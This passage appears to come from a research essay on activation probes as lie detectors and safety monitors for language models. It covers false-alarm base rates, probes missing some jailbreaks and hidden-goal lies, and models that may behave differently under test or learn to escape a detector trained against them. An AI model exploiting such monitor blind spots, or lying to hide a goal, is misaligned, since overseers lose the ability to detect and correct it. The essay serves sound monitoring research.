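Google has already deployed probes on these terms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that use a Gemini model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests that were hardest for the probe to classify, the combined error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars were wide. The monitor works whether or not Gemini represents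 cyberattacks in any philosophical sense, so requiring proof of that first would have kept Google from using it.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many for auditing models. Such a detector needs only a moderate signal, and it can target misbehaviour in general rather than lying. One argument for settling for this is that people mainly want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Another is that a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it and would then deny it honestly, so auditors have to look for bad goals directly anyway.

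The strong hope is that a detector will justify confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is dishonest. An example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of its goal across many conversations. A single harmful action could be a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

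AI companies already make claims of roughly this kind. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". The system card, a report published with the model, describes a use closer to the weak hope, in which Anthropic experimented with several ways of interpreting the model's internal activity as one part of a broader assessment.

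### Matching probes to kinds of deception

A company could build probes for the kinds of deception it worries about most instead of a general lie detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The standard deception probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single replacement raised this average by 0.032, while choosing the best of the 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

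The larger gain, 0.108, overstates how much specialization helps, partly because the researchers chose each specialized probe after seeing how all of them had scored on the test data. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe ought to work. The probe that matched the kind of deception beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight.

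A probe also has to match more than the kind of deception. Probes trained on part of each test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Running many specialized probes at once can also add false alarms. If 16 probes each flag a different 1% of honest replies, together they flag 16%.

A company might also have very few examples of the behaviour it wants to catch. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten examples of spam or dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of harmless examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of each. For the five best types of probe, the extra harmless examples raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, and the share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points respectively.

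So a company that catches a model deceiving users a few times may be able to train a probe to find similar cases. The evidence that such a probe would also work on different kinds of cases is weaker. When the spam probes were applied to text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 points. Spam is also a much simpler concept for a language model than a hidden plan, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge.

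### Where prediction runs out

A probe that detects a correlate of lying is useful only while the correlation holds. Its accuracy on past tests doesn't show whether it will work on kinds of cases those tests left out. To rely on it there, we need some reason to expect the correlation to hold, and a well-supported claim about what the probe detects could provide one. A probe that detects the model's belief that a statement is false should work on lies about new subjects, but one that detects disobedience will miss a lie that the user asked for.

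Cooney and colleagues also worry that a model might recognize a test and behave differently during it. The lies it tells during the test could then be easier to detect than those it tells later.

Safety arguments that cite a model's beliefs are harder to support with prediction alone, because they often rely on a detector staying silent. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it. They ask about the goal, the model denies having one, and a probe that flags 1% of honest denials doesn't react. If the probe catches 73.2% of such lies, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

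$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.268}{0.2 \times 0.268 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 6.3\%$$

But at its usual threshold, the same kind of probe did little better than random guessing on models trained to lie. If it detected only 5% of those lies, a response it didn't flag would still have a 19.3% chance of being a lie, down from 20% before the check.

Asking more questions helps much less than it seems to, because if the probe can't detect this model's way of lying, it will probably miss every denial. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how often the probe misses a kind of lie that researchers may never have observed.

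### What to add to usable information

Conditional usable information, $I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y \mid B)$, has a place for some of what a monitor needs. It names a decoder class $\mathcal{V}$, labels $Y$ and a baseline $B$, which can contain confounders. It also depends on a range of situations, because it is an average over data, but the notation doesn't show which data. It has no place for whether the model uses the information, how often the alarm is wrong, or what happens when the model changes. A report on a probe would need all seven:

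| What to add | Failure it would catch | Which hope needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder class and its cost | The decoder does most of the work, or is too expensive to run | Both |
| The range of situations, with some kinds held out of training | The probe fails on a new kind of case | Both |
| Information beyond named confounders | The probe reads something simpler, such as obedience | Mainly the strong hope |
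| Labels with verified beliefs | Some "lies" are reflexes or sincere mistakes | Only the strong hope |
| Evidence that the model uses the state | The model's behaviour doesn't depend on what the probe reads | Only the strong hope |
| Error rates at the alarm threshold | The monitor misses most cases or raises too many false alarms | Both |
| New tests after further training | The probe stops working when the model changes | Both |

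Researchers can report the description length of the labels and the computing power the decoder needs for each reply. They should also report how many probes they tried, because that search is part of fitting the decoder. Kramár and colleagues found that non-linear probes with the same design varied a lot with their random starting weights, and they benefited from training many and keeping the best. For the strong hope, it also helps to run the same decoder on a network with random weights. If it still succeeds, most of its success comes from the decoder itself rather than from what the network learned.

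The tests at Google are a good model for the range of situations in which a probe should be tested. Kramár and colleagues used nine kinds of test data, four of which had no counterpart in training: ordinary long prompts, attacks hidden in long prompts, known tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and attacks from an automated search. Older probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the researchers designed better probes, but attackers who adapted to the monitor remained a problem.

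Researchers should report a probe's results on the kind of case it handles worst, as well as its average. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts, linear probes on four models caught between 19% and 42% of jailbreaks on average. They caught none of the jailbreaks that add a strange string of characters to a request. A simple check for improbable text caught all of these in three of the four models.

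That result shows why confounders matter differently for the two hopes. For the weak hope, a company can use improbable text as a warning sign, and mainly needs to know what a probe adds to the simpler checks it already has. For the strong hope, researchers also have to control for likelihood, obedience and anything else that could explain the score without the model holding a belief. Conditional probing can measure what remains if the data include cases where the confounders don't match the label.

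Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared a text classifier with a combination of text and activations. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the text classifier caught 37.8% of high-stakes requests and the combination caught 64.2%. But when the task was to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, the text classifier caught two of 38 cases and the combination caught one. A gain like the first means little unless the study also describes its text classifier, because a strong enough classifier would make the activations unnecessary.

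The weak hope doesn't require verified labels if auditors can check the behaviour itself. Cooney and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to show that a model pursues a hidden goal and that the detector helps to catch it. For the strong hope, they describe three sources of evidence about a model's beliefs: its behaviour elsewhere, its internal activity, and how it acquired the belief. They don't think any one of these is enough. A report could give the probe's score separately for lies identified using one, two or three of these sources. If the score falls as the evidence gets stronger, the probe probably detects something other than lying.

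To test whether a model uses the state, researchers can change it and see whether behaviour that depends on the belief also changes. With the models that assume the user is female but deny it, for example, they could shift the activations along the probe's direction, hold the scores for obedience and likelihood fixed, and ask for a translation into French. If the probe reads the hidden belief, the model should start using masculine verb forms. If only the denial changes, the probe may have found a direction that affects the model's answers about the belief. A company pursuing the weak hope can skip this test.

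### One lie in 10,000 answers

Error rates deserve the most attention, because a monitor can meet every other condition and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 73.2% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.732 \times 0.0001}{0.732 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0073$$

or about 0.7%. In a million answers, the probe would flag 73 of the 100 lies and 9,999 honest answers. On a test with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, the same probe would be right 98.7% of the time when it raised an alarm.

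Catching more lies would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. It would rise to 0.95% with a detection rate of 96%, and to only 0.99% with perfect detection. For half the alarms to be real, the probe would have to flag no more than about one honest answer in 13,700 while still catching 73.2% of lies. A threshold that strict would almost certainly miss many more lies.

Polygraphs have the same problem. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the median AUROC across 52 laboratory datasets was 0.86, clearly better than chance. The council still advised the US government not to rely on polygraphs to screen employees for spies, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). Very few employees are spies, so most of those who fail the test are innocent.

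A monitor can still be useful for the weak hope even if 99% of its alarms are false. Lies are 73 times as common among the flagged answers as among all answers, so the flagged answers are worth checking more carefully. Suppose a slower check catches 90% of the lies among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. It would leave about 66 real alarms and 100 false ones per million answers, so 40% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag fiction as lying, for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

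### Why bits and AUROC hide the problem

Usable information depends on how common lies are in the test data. On a balanced test, the alarms in this example provide 0.49 bits per answer about whether the model lied. When one answer in 10,000 is a lie, they provide only 0.0004 bits. Even a perfect detector couldn't provide more than 0.0015 bits, because there is so little uncertainty about whether a typical answer is a lie. A paper can correctly report 0.49 bits for a balanced test, but that figure is a poor guide to how much information the monitor's operators will get when lies are rare.

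AUROC doesn't change with the number of lies, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too many honest answers. Here are two invented probes:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| How it ranks answers | Every lie is above 98% of honest answers and below the other 2% | 96% of lies are above every honest answer, and the rest are in random order |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
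| Usable information, balanced test | 0.93 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Lies caught at 1% false alarms | 0% | 96% |

Probe A extracts more information on average, but it is useless at this threshold because the highest-scoring 1% of honest answers all come before the first lie. (The figures in bits assume that each probe turns its scores into the best probabilities it can without changing their order.)

Similarly, a probe in Gao's tests had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether individual attempts to hijack an agent would succeed. But when Gao set a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, each with up to ten attempts, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. In another experiment, training a probe for low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and produced fewer false alarms. This result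 was exploratory, and the same approach failed with a stricter threshold.

A report should give the detection rate at the threshold the monitor will use, and test that threshold on realistic data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. On prompts from real users, linear probes at those thresholds flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless ones. Resetting the thresholds with real prompts reduced false alarms to about 5% or below, but the probes also caught fewer jailbreaks.

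Verifying a low false-alarm rate also takes many honest cases. If a threshold flags a share $\alpha$ of honest cases, the chance that $m$ independent ones all stay below it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Gao calculates that researchers need at least 59 honest cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. By the same formula, they need 299 for a rate of 1% and about 41,000 for the rate at which half the alarms in the example would be real. They need more if any honest case scores above the threshold. The cases must be independent, so variations on one conversation don't count separately.

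A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per answer or per conversation. If its mistakes are independent, a monitor with a 1% chance of flagging each honest answer will flag about 10% of honest conversations with ten answers and 63% of those with 100. But mistakes in the same conversation are often related, so if a person will review whole conversations, researchers have to measure the rate for whole conversations.

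### After the model changes

Even a well-tested probe can become less reliable when the model it monitors is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and requests that call for refusal. The study then applied the same probes to updated versions of the models. When the update only reduced the precision of the model's weights to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, it fell that much in 43–54% of cases.

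*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by about 0.08 to 0.10.

A probe's detection rate can fall substantially even when its AUROC falls only slightly. In Duan's study, the median change in AUROC for harmful requests after fine-tuning was −0.024, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. The purpose of the fine-tuning also doesn't reliably predict which probes will become less accurate. The probe for refusals stayed fairly accurate after training on refusals, but the probe for private information became much less accurate after training on private information.

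Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually survived but had mainly moved to a different direction. Aligning the updated model's activations with the old ones repaired all 111 failures tested, without new labels. Duan recommends checking probes after any fine-tuning, starting with the ones most likely to fail. Training a model against its own detector is a more serious risk, because the model may learn to escape detection without behaving any better.

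For the weak hope, researchers can recheck a probe after fine-tuning with the old test cases, provided that the labels describe the request and not the model, since a harmful request is still harmful after the update. Rechecking a lie detector for the strong hope takes more work, because fine-tuning can change what the model believes. An answer that was a lie before the update may be an honest mistake afterwards, so researchers have to verify the model's beliefs again before they can tell whether the probe still works.
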